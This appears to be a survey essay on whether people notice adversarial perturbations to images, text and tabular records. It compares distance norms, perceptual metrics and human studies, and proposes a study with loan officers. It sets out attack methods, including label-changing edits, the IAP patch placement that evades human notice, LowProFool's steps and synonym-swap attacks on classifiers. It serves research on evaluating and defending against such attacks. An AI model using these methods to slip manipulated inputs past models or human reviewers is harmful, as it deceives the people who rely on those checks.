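For each of three norms, Sharif and colleagues compared three groups of people, with each person labelling 25 images. The first group saw unaltered images. The second saw images that an attack had altered to fool a neural network. The third saw images that the researchers had altered by about the same distance, but in ways designed to mislead people too.

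For ℓ0, a member of the team edited 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. The edits touched 4.5% of the pixels on average, about 35 out of 784, which is slightly less than the 4.9% that the automatic attack changed. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the software searched at a fixed distance for versions with a low SSIM. The table shows how often people chose the correct label:

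| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of the pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People scored 3%, while guessing among the ten labels would give 10%. This means they saw a different digit, not an unclear one, and they rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5. A limit on the number of changed pixels therefore does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Sharif and colleagues stress that this finding concerns the limits, not existing attacks, which may produce subtler changes than the limits allow.

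The middle column is weaker evidence that a change goes unnoticed. An ℓ2 distance of 6, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in one of these photographs, changes each value by 0.11, or about 28 of the 255 steps between black and white. Kurakin and colleagues regarded changes of only up to 16 steps as slight noise. People still named 89% of the images correctly, and Sharif and colleagues concluded that 6 was a reasonable limit. But someone can recognise a horse in a picture and still notice that the picture has been altered, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that inconspicuousness needs a separate test.

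Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built attacks whose whole purpose is to change the correct label. In one of their examples, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. For an image of an 8, the ℓ0 version of the attack proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the most similar training image of another digit, say a 3, allowing for small shifts and rotations.
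2. It calculates the difference between the two images and splits it into patches.
3. It adds some of the patches to the 8 and looks for the smallest set that makes people read a 3.

Human labellers then judged 100 altered digits for each norm. An attack counted as successful if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label:

| Limit | Share of digits that changed their label, automatic attack | Same, made by hand |
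|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | Not reported |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

This also matters for defences. One of the models tested was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test digits, to keep giving the original label under any change within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as guessing, because the guarantee preserved the original label even when the changes had made that label wrong.

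The same can happen with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch visible.

They also prove that constructing a distance aligned with human labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned if, for every image, all images with the same label are closer to it than any image with a different label. With such a distance, someone could keep one example of each label and classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

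The definition is very demanding, however, because every photograph of a goldfinch would have to be closer to every other photograph of a goldfinch than to any photograph of a pineapple. A measure that only predicts whether someone will notice a change to one photograph does not have to meet this standard, so the proof does not rule it out.

### Large changes that hardly show

Norms can also be large when people may notice little difference. In a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All the norms reach their maximum, but the result is still a picture of thin stripes.

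Sharif and colleagues give the example of two photographs, of a dog and a horse, that another team had shifted and rotated slightly. Each photograph looks much the same, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 colour values changed. The ℓ2 distance is at least 15.8, more than twice the distance at which people in Sharif and colleagues' experiment mislabelled 43% of the images. The ℓ∞ distance is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

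Changes of colour and texture can have the same effect. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* describes two attacks of this kind, cAdv and tAdv, and compares them with BIM. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people stated a preference between images, and a score of 0.5 means that they preferred the altered image as often as the original:

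| Attack | Normal version | Version with larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, changes to individual pixels | 0.497 | 0.332 |
| cAdv, recolouring | 0.476 | 0.437 |
| tAdv, texture | 0.433 | 0.406 |

BIM's score fell sharply when its average ℓ∞ distance rose to about 0.34, while the scores of the other two attacks fell only a little. This suggests that people tolerate a green car turned blue far more readily than noise of the same size. They might still notice the colour change if they saw the original next to it.

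In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people saw both images, one after the other. They called a slightly warped photograph "different" in 8% to 37% of cases, depending on how strong the warping was, and a recoloured one in 14% to 75%. Warping and recolouring are therefore harder to see than their norms suggest, but far from invisible to someone who can compare the two images.

### When a change becomes visible

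Sen and colleagues measured how strong a change must be to become visible. Participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time, stopping when they could just see a difference. In four of the 34 trials, an obvious change appeared at step 20. The analysis excluded 26 of the 68 people because they did not stop within two steps of that step.

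If people judged changes by some norm, every change that is just visible in a given photograph would have the same norm. The median distances were far apart:

| Photograph and norm | One change | Another change |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, ℓ1 | FGSM noise: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
| Macaw, ℓ2 | PGD noise: 1,049 | Lower contrast everywhere: 4,402 |
| Cat, ℓ∞ | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 35 | Rectangle of 101 by 101 pixels: 12 |

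Each photograph consists of 268,203 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. In the panda photograph, FGSM noise became visible when the numbers changed by about four steps on average. In the famous panda image by Goodfellow and colleagues, they changed by one step, which fits the observation that people could not see the noise. In the macaw photograph, people noticed PGD noise at an average change of about two steps, but a uniform loss of contrast only at about eight and a half.

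These comparisons rule out individual norms. To rule out all of them at once, Sen and colleagues changed a chosen set of s numbers by the same amount a. The norm of such a change is a × s^(1/p), where p is 1 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and so on. If two changes affect equally many numbers, they have the same norm only if a is also the same, whatever p is. In the cat photograph, changes to 288 numbers became visible at a = 62 when they were scattered over the image, but at a = 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. No value of p can account for this difference, because a norm ignores where the changes are.

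Norms also don't account for edges. In the panda photograph, people noticed a change to a large rectangle at a median of 6 steps, but noticed the same kind of change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Under every norm, the change to the whole picture should have been visible first. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the rectangle's outline against the black and white fur.

Attackers can use location to make changes harder to notice. *IAP* (2025) introduces an attack that changes only a patch of the image and places the patch where it is hard to see. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning looked at pairs of images, one clean and one altered, and chose which was altered, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers. They identified 4.2% of the IAP images, about 12 out of 280, compared with 94.5% of those from another patch attack, MPGD.

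Three studies, including one by Laidlaw and colleagues, show how often people notice changes under the ℓ∞ limits that researchers commonly use. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) is about noise that protects photographs from being used to personalise an image generator. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that answer questions about images.

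| Largest change, in steps out of 255 | Pairs that people called "different" (2020) | Correct answers (2025) | Altered images that people marked as altered (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | – | – |
| 4 | 11% | About chance | – |
| 8 | 39% | 60.8% | 27.4% |
| 16 | – | – | 42% |

The columns need different baselines. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants called 4.1% of identical pairs "different". In the 2025 study, guessing gives 50%, so if people either saw the noise or guessed, they saw it in about 22% of cases at 8 steps. Some of the 27.4% in the 2026 study must be guesses, because people also marked some clean images as altered and judged clean images less accurately at 8 steps than at 16.

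The attacks and photographs also differ, but the results agree reasonably well. Changes of up to 4 steps mostly go unnoticed, and at 8 steps between a fifth and two fifths of answers reflect a visible change. It is therefore too generous to call an attack imperceptible because it stays within 8 steps, and even more so if the limit is 16 steps.

How often people notice a perturbation depends on the attack as well as the limit on its size. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* includes a second test, in which ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16 steps. They marked 84% of the images from AnyAttack as altered, 54% of those from SSA-CWA and about 30% of those from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. All 40 images were altered, but the participants were told that only half were and had to choose exactly 20, so the four rates must average 50%. The test therefore ranks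 the attacks but doesn't show how many images people would have noticed on their own.

Asking people which altered image is closest to the original doesn't show whether they can see the changes. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people looked at a source image and up to 20 altered versions and picked the five most similar ones. They could do this even if every version looked badly damaged.

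### Whether perceptual metrics do better

Fezza and colleagues showed 18 people photographs altered by attacks, each next to its original, in a room with controlled lighting. The participants rated the alterations from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Fezza and colleagues then checked how well 15 fidelity metrics and three norms predicted the average ratings. The table gives some of the results. The first column is the correlation after fitting a curve to each metric, and the second is the rank correlation, which measures only how closely the metric's ordering of the images matches the ratings.

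| Metric | Correlation after curve fitting | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| ℓ2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| ℓ0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable, although they call ℓ2 acceptable. Their results support this conclusion only for ℓ∞. ℓ2 ties for second among the 18 measures by rank correlation and beats SSIM.

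The tie with PSNR is no coincidence. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is calculated from the ℓ2 distance:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 × √n / ℓ2)

Here n is the number of values in the image, each on a scale from 0 to 255. All the images in the experiment were the same size, so PSNR falls whenever ℓ2 rises, and the two rank the images identically. PSNR does better in the first column only because the fitted curve suits its logarithmic scale, so replacing ℓ2 with PSNR would bring no benefit.

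The high correlations are also partly due to the wide range of damage tested. Fezza and colleagues chose attack settings that produced everything from invisible to severe changes. FGSM's budgets, for instance, ran from 0.002 to 0.4. Almost any measure of size separates a nearly untouched photograph from a ruined one. In Sen and colleagues' macaw example, ℓ2 differed by a factor of four between two equally visible changes. An error of that size would be serious near the point where people start to notice changes, but it barely affects a ranking over a two-hundredfold range.

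The six attacks were also alike: all of them follow the model's gradient and change individual pixels. Sen and colleagues compared noise with rectangles, scattered dots and a loss of contrast, and found that the norms perform poorly on these. ℓ2 can therefore do well on one family of attacks but poorly across different kinds of change.

Like the norms, SSIM can rate images that people see as similar as far apart, and images that people see as different as close. Sharif and colleagues report that the shifted horse has an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original, where 1 means identical. Swapping one actor's face for another's gave an SSIM of 0.95 with the original photograph, while adding random noise to the original gave 0.87, so the picture of a different person scored as more similar than a noisy picture of the same person.

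Sen and colleagues rejected SSIM because changes that were just visible scored differently depending on the type of change. They rejected the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one image's histogram into the other's, for the same reason. A uniform change to the whole cat photograph reached a much larger earth mover's distance before anyone saw it than a change to a small rectangle did.

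Their third alternative used a network embedding. They fed both images into Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and measured the distance between the two lists of 2,048 numbers in its last hidden layer. In the macaw photograph, scattered dots became visible at a median distance of 1.8, but PGD noise did not become visible until 13.6.

This result need not contradict the success of LPIPS, which also relies on a network. A network classifies an image directly from its last hidden layer, and an attack on the network is designed to change that classification. Sen and colleagues had created the PGD noise to fool the same Inception v3, so it is not surprising that an invisible change produced a large distance in that layer.

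LPIPS uses the activations, or outputs, of many layers. Laidlaw and colleagues scale the activations at each position to a length of 1 and adjust for the size of the layer. They join the results into one long list, φ(x), and take the ℓ2 distance between the lists for the two images:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Early layers respond to edges and textures, so they reflect changes that the final layer ignores. In the experiments on people, the best version of LPIPS used AlexNet, an older network that was not under attack. Even a network with random weights predicted people's answers better than ℓ2 did. Sen and colleagues' rejection of one network embedding therefore does not apply to LPIPS, which they did not test.

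None of the measures fits perfectly, and Sen and colleagues also looked for the one that varied least across all the changes their participants had found just visible. This was the ℓ3 norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes. It gives more weight to large individual changes than ℓ2 does, but less than ℓ∞. Even the ℓ3 distances varied considerably, and a ranking based on three photographs may not hold for others.

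### What a correlation of 0.94 means

Laidlaw and colleagues tested seven attacks at three strengths each. For each of these 21 settings, they calculated the average LPIPS distance and the share of answers that were "different". The correlation between the two across the 21 settings was 0.94, so LPIPS predicts well which attack settings people notice more often, even across attacks as varied as noise, warping and recolouring.

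An attacker who wants to get one photograph past one person needs to know something else, and averages can hide it. In this invented example, each of three attack settings has two images:

| Setting | LPIPS and share noticed, image 1 | LPIPS and share noticed, image 2 | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 20% | 0.3, 0% | 0.2, 10% |
| B | 0.3, 40% | 0.5, 20% | 0.4, 30% |
| C | 0.5, 60% | 0.7, 40% | 0.6, 50% |

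The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1, but the correlation over the six individual images is only 0.45. Two images have the same distance of 0.3, yet nobody notices the change to one and 40% of people notice the change to the other. Within each setting, fewer people notice the change to the image with the larger distance.

Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks, PPGD and LPA, that search within a fixed LPIPS limit. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes made by PPGD and 27% of those made by LPA. At a limit of 1, they noticed 25% and 45%. A limit on LPIPS therefore does not fix the chance that people notice a change, although the two attacks may not use up the limit to the same degree, so the actual distances could differ.

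Laidlaw and colleagues published their images and answers, so anyone could calculate the correlation for individual images. The estimate would be noisy because each pair received only about five answers. A pair that half of all people would call different could easily get only one "different" answer out of five, or as many as four.

The three studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest because they tested different things. Sen and colleagues found that none of the measures they tested gives the same value for all changes that are just visible. Fezza and colleagues found that most of the measures they tested can rank images by damage over a wide range. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS can rank attack settings by visibility. A measure may pass the last two tests and still be a poor guide to whether someone will notice the change to a particular photograph.

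### Without the original

Researchers still usually evaluate altered images with measures calculated by software. Of 32 papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed in 2019, 27 relied on pixel norms, and half of those did so because other papers had. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists the usual measures as PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID, which compares the features of real and generated images. It notes that researchers "sometimes" add a study with people.

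Recent studies have improved most in how they test people who can't see the original image. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reviewed human studies of "unrestricted" attacks, which change colours or content without a limit on the norm of the perturbation, and found that none gave statistically sound results. In their own experiment, 346 participants each saw 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones, mostly without the matching originals, and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). To take part, people had to pass a colour-blindness test and identify the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Six further images were attention checks.

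Earlier studies often looked for a significant difference between altered and unaltered images and took its absence as a sign that people couldn't tell them apart. Sharif and colleagues, for instance, found no significant difference between 93% and 89% correct labels, with groups of 25 and 38 people. A study this small can easily miss a real difference, so not finding one is weak evidence that none exists.

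Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test. They assume that people rate altered and unaltered images differently, by more than 0.2 points on average, and call an attack imperceptible only if the ratings rule this out. In their first experiment, the unaltered photographs had an average rating of 0.92, close to "probably real". For an attack to count as imperceptible, its images would have needed an average between 0.72 and 1.12, with enough ratings to exclude chance.

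None of the six attacks passed. Three change the photograph's colours, throughout or in selected regions, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. One of the colour attacks, cAdv, had almost matched the originals in the 2019 preference study. The 2025 participants answered a different question. They had also practised spotting modified images, so they were probably more suspicious than someone who comes across a photograph by chance.

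Fazlija and colleagues attacked a network trained to withstand changes of up to 4 steps out of 255. Successful attacks therefore had to make larger or different changes, which people are more likely to see, so the results do not show that the same six attacks would be visible if used against an ordinary network.

An average rating can also hide a few conspicuous images. If an attack leaves the ratings of 96 of 100 photographs unchanged, but the other four drop from "definitely real" to "definitely modified", the average falls by 0.16. With enough ratings, the attack would count as imperceptible, although anyone who saw one of the four would notice the change. Reporting the share of images that most people consider modified would reveal these cases.

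Fazlija and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, as a cheaper substitute for human raters. It consistently recognised the altered photographs for four of the six attacks, and they recommend it as a preliminary screen. An attack that GPT-4o flags probably needs more work, but one it misses may still be obvious to people, as the other two attacks were.

Even researchers who accept the need for human judgements do not always have them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reverses the usual attack, so that people should lose track of what an image shows sooner than the model does. It describes a plan to test this on people, in which no participant would see the same photograph at two strengths, unaltered images would serve as attention checks, and images with random noise would provide a comparison. But its reported results come from proxies, so the claim about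 human accuracy remains untested in that paper.

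## What people and experts notice in altered text and records

Nobody reads the thousands of pixel values in a photograph one by one, but a sentence or a loan application consists of a few separate items that a reader can check in turn. Someone with both versions of a sentence can always find the changed word, so Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked whether readers who see only the altered text become suspicious. Several studies have tested this with text, but there is far less evidence about tables.

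### How often readers suspect altered text

The most common attacks on text swap words for supposed synonyms until the model gives a wrong answer. In one case, a model rated a film review beginning "Skip the film" as negative, then as positive after an attack changed "film" to "films".

Morris and colleagues mixed 100 film reviews altered by an attack called TextFooler with genuine reviews. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judged whether each was real or computer-altered. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran a larger study with nine attacks (*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 2023). Each participant judged five altered and five genuine reviews, one at a time. Participants then looked for the changed words in four more altered reviews, and finally saw those four next to the originals.

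| | Morris and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Crowd workers, ten answers per review | 378 adults |
| Length of the reviews | 20 words on average | Up to 50 words |
| Altered reviews that people called altered | 57% | 60% |
| Genuine reviews that people called altered | 19% | 21% |
| Altered reviews in which people noticed something, after correcting for guesses | 47% | 50% |

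The last row assumes that people who don't notice the change suspect an altered review as often as a genuine one. If so, about half of the altered reviews would get past a reader who has been told to look for alterations.

The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the reviews differed in how many of their words had been changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% of their words changed, and the average was about a quarter. TextFooler changed 19% of the words in Morris and colleagues' film reviews.

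When Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants how many words had changed, the participants found 52% of the changed words. Random guessing would have found about a quarter, so they did better than chance but still missed almost half.

### Suspicious, ungrammatical or different in meaning

A change that goes unnoticed can still change a text's correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked participants whether reviews were positive or negative, and the answers matched the original label for 89% of the genuine reviews and 72% of the altered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of altered reviews in a different class, but participants also did this with 11% of the genuine reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points.

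The attacks differ widely here:

| Attack | Label unchanged, according to readers | Altered reviews that people called altered |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55% | 51% |
| CLARE | 55% | 56% |
| FGA | 84% | 47% |
| TextFooler | 86% | 62% |
| PSO | 64% | 69% |

BAE and CLARE raised less suspicion than TextFooler but changed the meaning far more often. Both use a language model to propose replacement words that fit the sentence. "Great" and "awful" fit equally well in many film reviews, so a replacement can read naturally and still reverse the reviewer's opinion. A record can likewise look ordinary after an attack has moved it into the other class.

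*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines 26,600 word swaps made by PWWS, an attack that uses a dictionary of synonyms, and finds that only 20% matched the sense of the original word. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" when a travel agent recommends caution, but not in "I highly recommend it". The 20% is an estimate because software decided which sense applied.

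The wording of a question also affects the answer. Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered texts and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The attacks TextFooler and GeneticAttack averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum. They warn that people who are asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings because most of the words are the same. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) asked about similarity, which may explain part of its favourable result, but it also had workers rate pairs of identical texts, which is a useful check.

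Grammatical errors probably did make readers suspicious in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The questionnaire asked whether a text "respects" the rules of grammar, and participants called 73% of the texts with a "no" computer-altered, compared with 45% of those with a "yes". Dyrmishi and colleagues report that errors did not make readers suspicious and that participants found them more often in texts they believed to be genuine, but they probably misread "yes" as meaning that a text had errors.

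Two other results support this reading. Participants who saw both versions judged that BERTAttack added errors most often (55%) and CLARE least often (16%). In the disputed column, BERTAttack is lowest and CLARE highest, and the two columns correlate at −0.91 across the nine attacks. Participants also seemed to report fewer errors as more words changed, while a grammar checker found more. If "yes" means "no errors", both contradictions disappear, and bad grammar does make readers suspicious.

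How clearly a text reads had an even stronger connection with suspicion:

| Clarity rating | Altered reviews that people called altered |
|---|---|
| 1, not clear | 87% |
| 2, barely clear | 76% |
| 3, almost clear | 57% |
| 4, very clear | 26% |

At the highest rating, people suspected altered reviews only slightly more often than genuine ones. But participants answered both questions about the same text in quick succession, so a reader who found a text odd may have marked it down on both.

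### Whether automatic measures predict suspicion

Three of the four metrics for tables have counterparts for text. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) uses all three: the share of words changed (sparsity), a computed score for similarity in meaning (proximity) and how predictable the text is to a language model (deviation).

Of the four criteria, sparsity has the most direct support. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that as more words changed, readers became more suspicious and found the meaning less clear, but the share of changed words did not predict whether they gave the original label. Changing a small share of the words can still alter the meaning, as when TextFooler changed one word in eight to turn a "hardly memorable" film into a "just memorable" one.

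Proximity in text is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. A similarity of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. If both embeddings are vectors of length 1, a similarity of c corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of √(2 − 2c), so setting a minimum similarity also sets a maximum ℓ2 distance.

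TextFooler accepts a replacement word with a similarity of at least 0.5, or a distance of up to 1. Morris and colleagues asked people which swaps preserve meaning and raised the minimum to 0.9, or a distance of up to 0.45. They also required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole sentences and added a grammar checker. On the film reviews, the stricter attack had these results:

| | TextFooler | Stricter version |
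|---|---|---|
| Rating for preserved meaning | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Words changed | 19% | 11% |
| Correct guesses, real or altered (50% is chance) | 69% | 59% |
| Attack success rate | 87% | 11% |

The tighter limit on distance was associated with less suspicion, but the stricter attack also changed fewer words, so proximity may not be the reason. The stricter attack also succeeded on only about 11% of reviews, probably those that needed the smallest changes. Removing only the minimum word similarity raised the success rate to 53%, while removing only the grammar checker raised it to 12%. Chiang and Lee explain that the checker has so little effect because it misses most wrong verb forms. They add that similarity limits do not reliably exclude replacements with a different meaning.

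Perplexity is the counterpart of deviation for text. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If each of four words has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. If an attack replaces one of them with a word that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other words keep their probabilities, the perplexity rises to 56. In a text of 20 words, the same swap raises it only to 14. Perplexity can therefore miss one very odd word in a long text, just as the Mahalanobis distance can miss one extreme value in a table with many columns.

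A perplexity cut-off that works for long texts can wrongly flag short ones. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a perplexity of 395 for the ordinary sentence "that's a cheat" and 6,740 for "that proves perfect cheat", so such a cut-off would flag both.

Neither of the two main studies compared all these measures with readers' suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only the share of words changed, and Morris and colleagues fitted embedding similarity to ratings of meaning. It is therefore unknown whether perplexity or similarity predicts which texts readers suspect after accounting for the number of words changed.

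### LowProFool's picture of an expert

Anyone who reads English can tell that "a grates, lanky flick" is wrong, but few people can tell whether an insulin value is wrong. Ballet and colleagues designed LowProFool around their assumption that a loan officer barely looks at the less important features.

The attack weights each feature by the absolute value of its correlation with the outcome, scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. It then multiplies each feature's change by its weight and takes the ℓ2 norm of the results. If income has a correlation of 0.40 with loan repayment and the number of pets has a correlation of 0.04, their weights are about 0.995 and 0.0995. A change of 0.10 in income then counts as about 0.10, while a change of 0.50 in pets counts as about 0.05.

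The attack then works as follows:

1. It starts from the original record and calculates the model's error for the answer the attacker wants, plus a penalty, λ times the weighted norm.
2. It moves all the features a small step in the direction that lowers this total.
3. It clips each feature to the range found in the data and repeats.
4. Among all the versions that fooled the model, it returns the one with the lowest weighted norm.

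On four credit data sets, LowProFool fooled the model on 86% to 97% of records. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's by ordinary ℓ2 distance, but smaller on every data set by LowProFool's own weighted distance. On the Australian credit data, however, the altered record was almost four times as far from the original by that weighted distance as the nearest other customer's record was.

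The strategy works only if the model relies on features an expert would ignore. Suppose an attacker must raise a model's weighted sum by 3 to change its answer, and the model gives glucose a weight of 5 and skin thickness a weight of 0.5, with both features scaled from 0 to 1. Moving skin thickness across its whole range adds only 0.5, so the attacker has to change glucose. This is probably why LowProFool raised glucose to 199 in both diabetes cases published by He and colleagues, even though a doctor who suspected diabetes would look at glucose too.

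The starting point may make this worse, because the penalty is zero before anything has changed. The first step therefore mostly follows the model's error and changes the features with the largest weights the most. If that step is large, glucose changes a lot before the penalty can limit it.

Correlation is also a crude guide to what experts check. If both very low and very high blood pressure indicate illness, the correlation between blood pressure and illness can be zero. LowProFool would then treat blood pressure as a feature no doctor checks. A loan officer may also check the fields that a payslip or bank statement can confirm, whatever their correlation with repayment. Ballet and colleagues chose correlation for its simplicity and note that other models of expert knowledge are possible.

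LowProFool does poorly on sensitivity. He and colleagues report these scores:

| Data set | Model | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | LowProFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 0.29 | 0.48 | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Diabetes | Multilayer perceptron | 0.36 | 0.57 | 1.19 | 1.75 |
| Diabetes | Linear support vector machine | – | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.69 |
| Breast Cancer | Logistic regression | 0.38 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 1.99 |
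| Breast Cancer | Multilayer perceptron | 0.24 | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| Breast Cancer | Linear support vector machine | – | 0.45 | 1.06 | 1.94 |

On Diabetes, LowProFool's score is two to three times DeepFool's. LowProFool does better than DeepFool only against the logistic regression on Breast Cancer, probably because DeepFool overshoots on that model.

An expert might not notice LowProFool's changes even if they have a high sensitivity score. Sensitivity gives the most weight to features that vary little, while LowProFool gives the most weight to features that correlate with the outcome. If most loan applicants have one pet or none, and pets correlate weakly with the loan decision, adding three pets produces a high sensitivity score and a low LowProFool score. Which score better predicts what loan officers would notice depends on whether they care about pets.

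### No sign of a test with experts

Neither Ballet and colleagues nor He and colleagues asked experts to judge altered records, and Simonetto and colleagues noted the same gap in 2024.

A search of the preprint repository arXiv found no studies in which clinicians, loan officers or fraud analysts judged altered records. The search did not cover medical databases such as PubMed or the wider web, so such studies may exist elsewhere. Banks may also have tested their own staff without publishing the results.

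The studies of text cannot fill this gap because their participants judged ordinary language, but they do suggest that a study of records needs genuine records as controls. People also suspected 19% and 21% of the genuine reviews, and without those figures for comparison, the altered reviews would seem easier to detect than they were.

### A study that would test the four metrics

Loan officers would be suitable participants, since Ballet and colleagues' scenario is about them. The researchers could take 200 genuine applications and prepare several altered versions of each, all of which make the same model give a wrong answer. No officer would see two versions of the same application. Comparing the officers' answers across versions of the same application would separate the effect of the alteration from how unusual the original application was.

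Using only the output of existing attacks would make the results hard to interpret, because the metrics rise and fall together. If one metric has a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the others, the variance of its estimated effect is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about five times what it would be without the overlap. The researchers should therefore add changes they have designed to separate the metrics:

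| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years older with 10,000 more income, or with 10,000 less (changes C and D) | Deviation | Proximity, sparsity, sensitivity |
| One feature changed by 0.20, or four by 0.10 each, all uncorrelated and with equal standard deviations | Sparsity, sensitivity | Proximity (ℓ2), deviation |
| The same change to a feature that predicts repayment, or to one that does not, both uncorrelated with the rest and with equal standard deviations | LowProFool's weighted distance | All four metrics |

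The last comparison tests LowProFool's assumption directly. Adding the Feature Importance Guided Attack, which He and colleagues describe as changing the most influential features, would also test it. If the assumption is right, officers should notice that attack's changes more often than LowProFool's when the changes are of similar size.

Half of the officers would see single applications, and the other half would see each application next to an earlier copy. Officers with both versions can find any difference if they have enough time, so they should get about as long per application as they do at work. Some of their pairs should be identical, and some should differ for an innocent reason, such as a pay rise the applicant reported. Otherwise, an officer who flags every difference would seem good at spotting fraud.

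The officers should see the model's recommendation, as they would at work, because an altered application has to be credible alongside it. They would first decide whether to approve the loan, then say whether they would send the application for further checks, and then mark any field that worried them. Researchers can compare the approvals with those for the genuine version, and use the marks to see which fields draw officers' attention.

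A yes-or-no question is better than a fine scale because judges agree more when they have fewer options. In Morris and colleagues' ratings of meaning, an average of about five of the ten judges chose the most common of the five answers. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), annotators judged altered translations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.30 to 0.37 for detailed grades and 0.64 for a choice between two broad classes.

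Altered applications should be a minority, because people who expect many fakes become more suspicious. If 40 officers in one group each judge 50 applications, 10 of which are altered, they give 400 answers about altered applications and 1,600 about genuine ones. If they flag 30% of the altered applications and 20% of the genuine ones, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The real uncertainty would be larger, because answers from the same officer, or about the same application, tend to be alike.

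A logistic regression could then estimate what each metric adds. If p is the probability that an officer flags an application, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = officer + application + b₁ × proximity + b₂ × sparsity + b₃ × deviation + b₄ × sensitivity

The first two terms account for officers who flag a lot and applications that look odd even before the attack. Change C has a deviation of 1.05 and change D has a deviation of 3.16, and their other metrics are equal. If b₃ is 0.8 and officers flag 20% of the applications with change C, the model predicts that they flag about 57% of those with change D.

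To test whether deviation predicts detection beyond the other metrics, the researchers would fit the model with and without it and compare how well each version predicts answers about held-out applications. They would repeat this for each metric. Each group needs its own model, since sparsity may matter only to people who have two copies to compare. For officers who see a single application, the researchers should also test distance from the average application as a predictor.

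The study should also include people without lending experience. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants with professional-level English identified 65% of altered reviews as altered, compared with 57% for native speakers. They describe this as higher accuracy but give no separate figures for genuine reviews, so the professional group may have been more suspicious of all reviews. Loan officers would show expertise only if they flagged more altered applications than lay people without also flagging more genuine ones.
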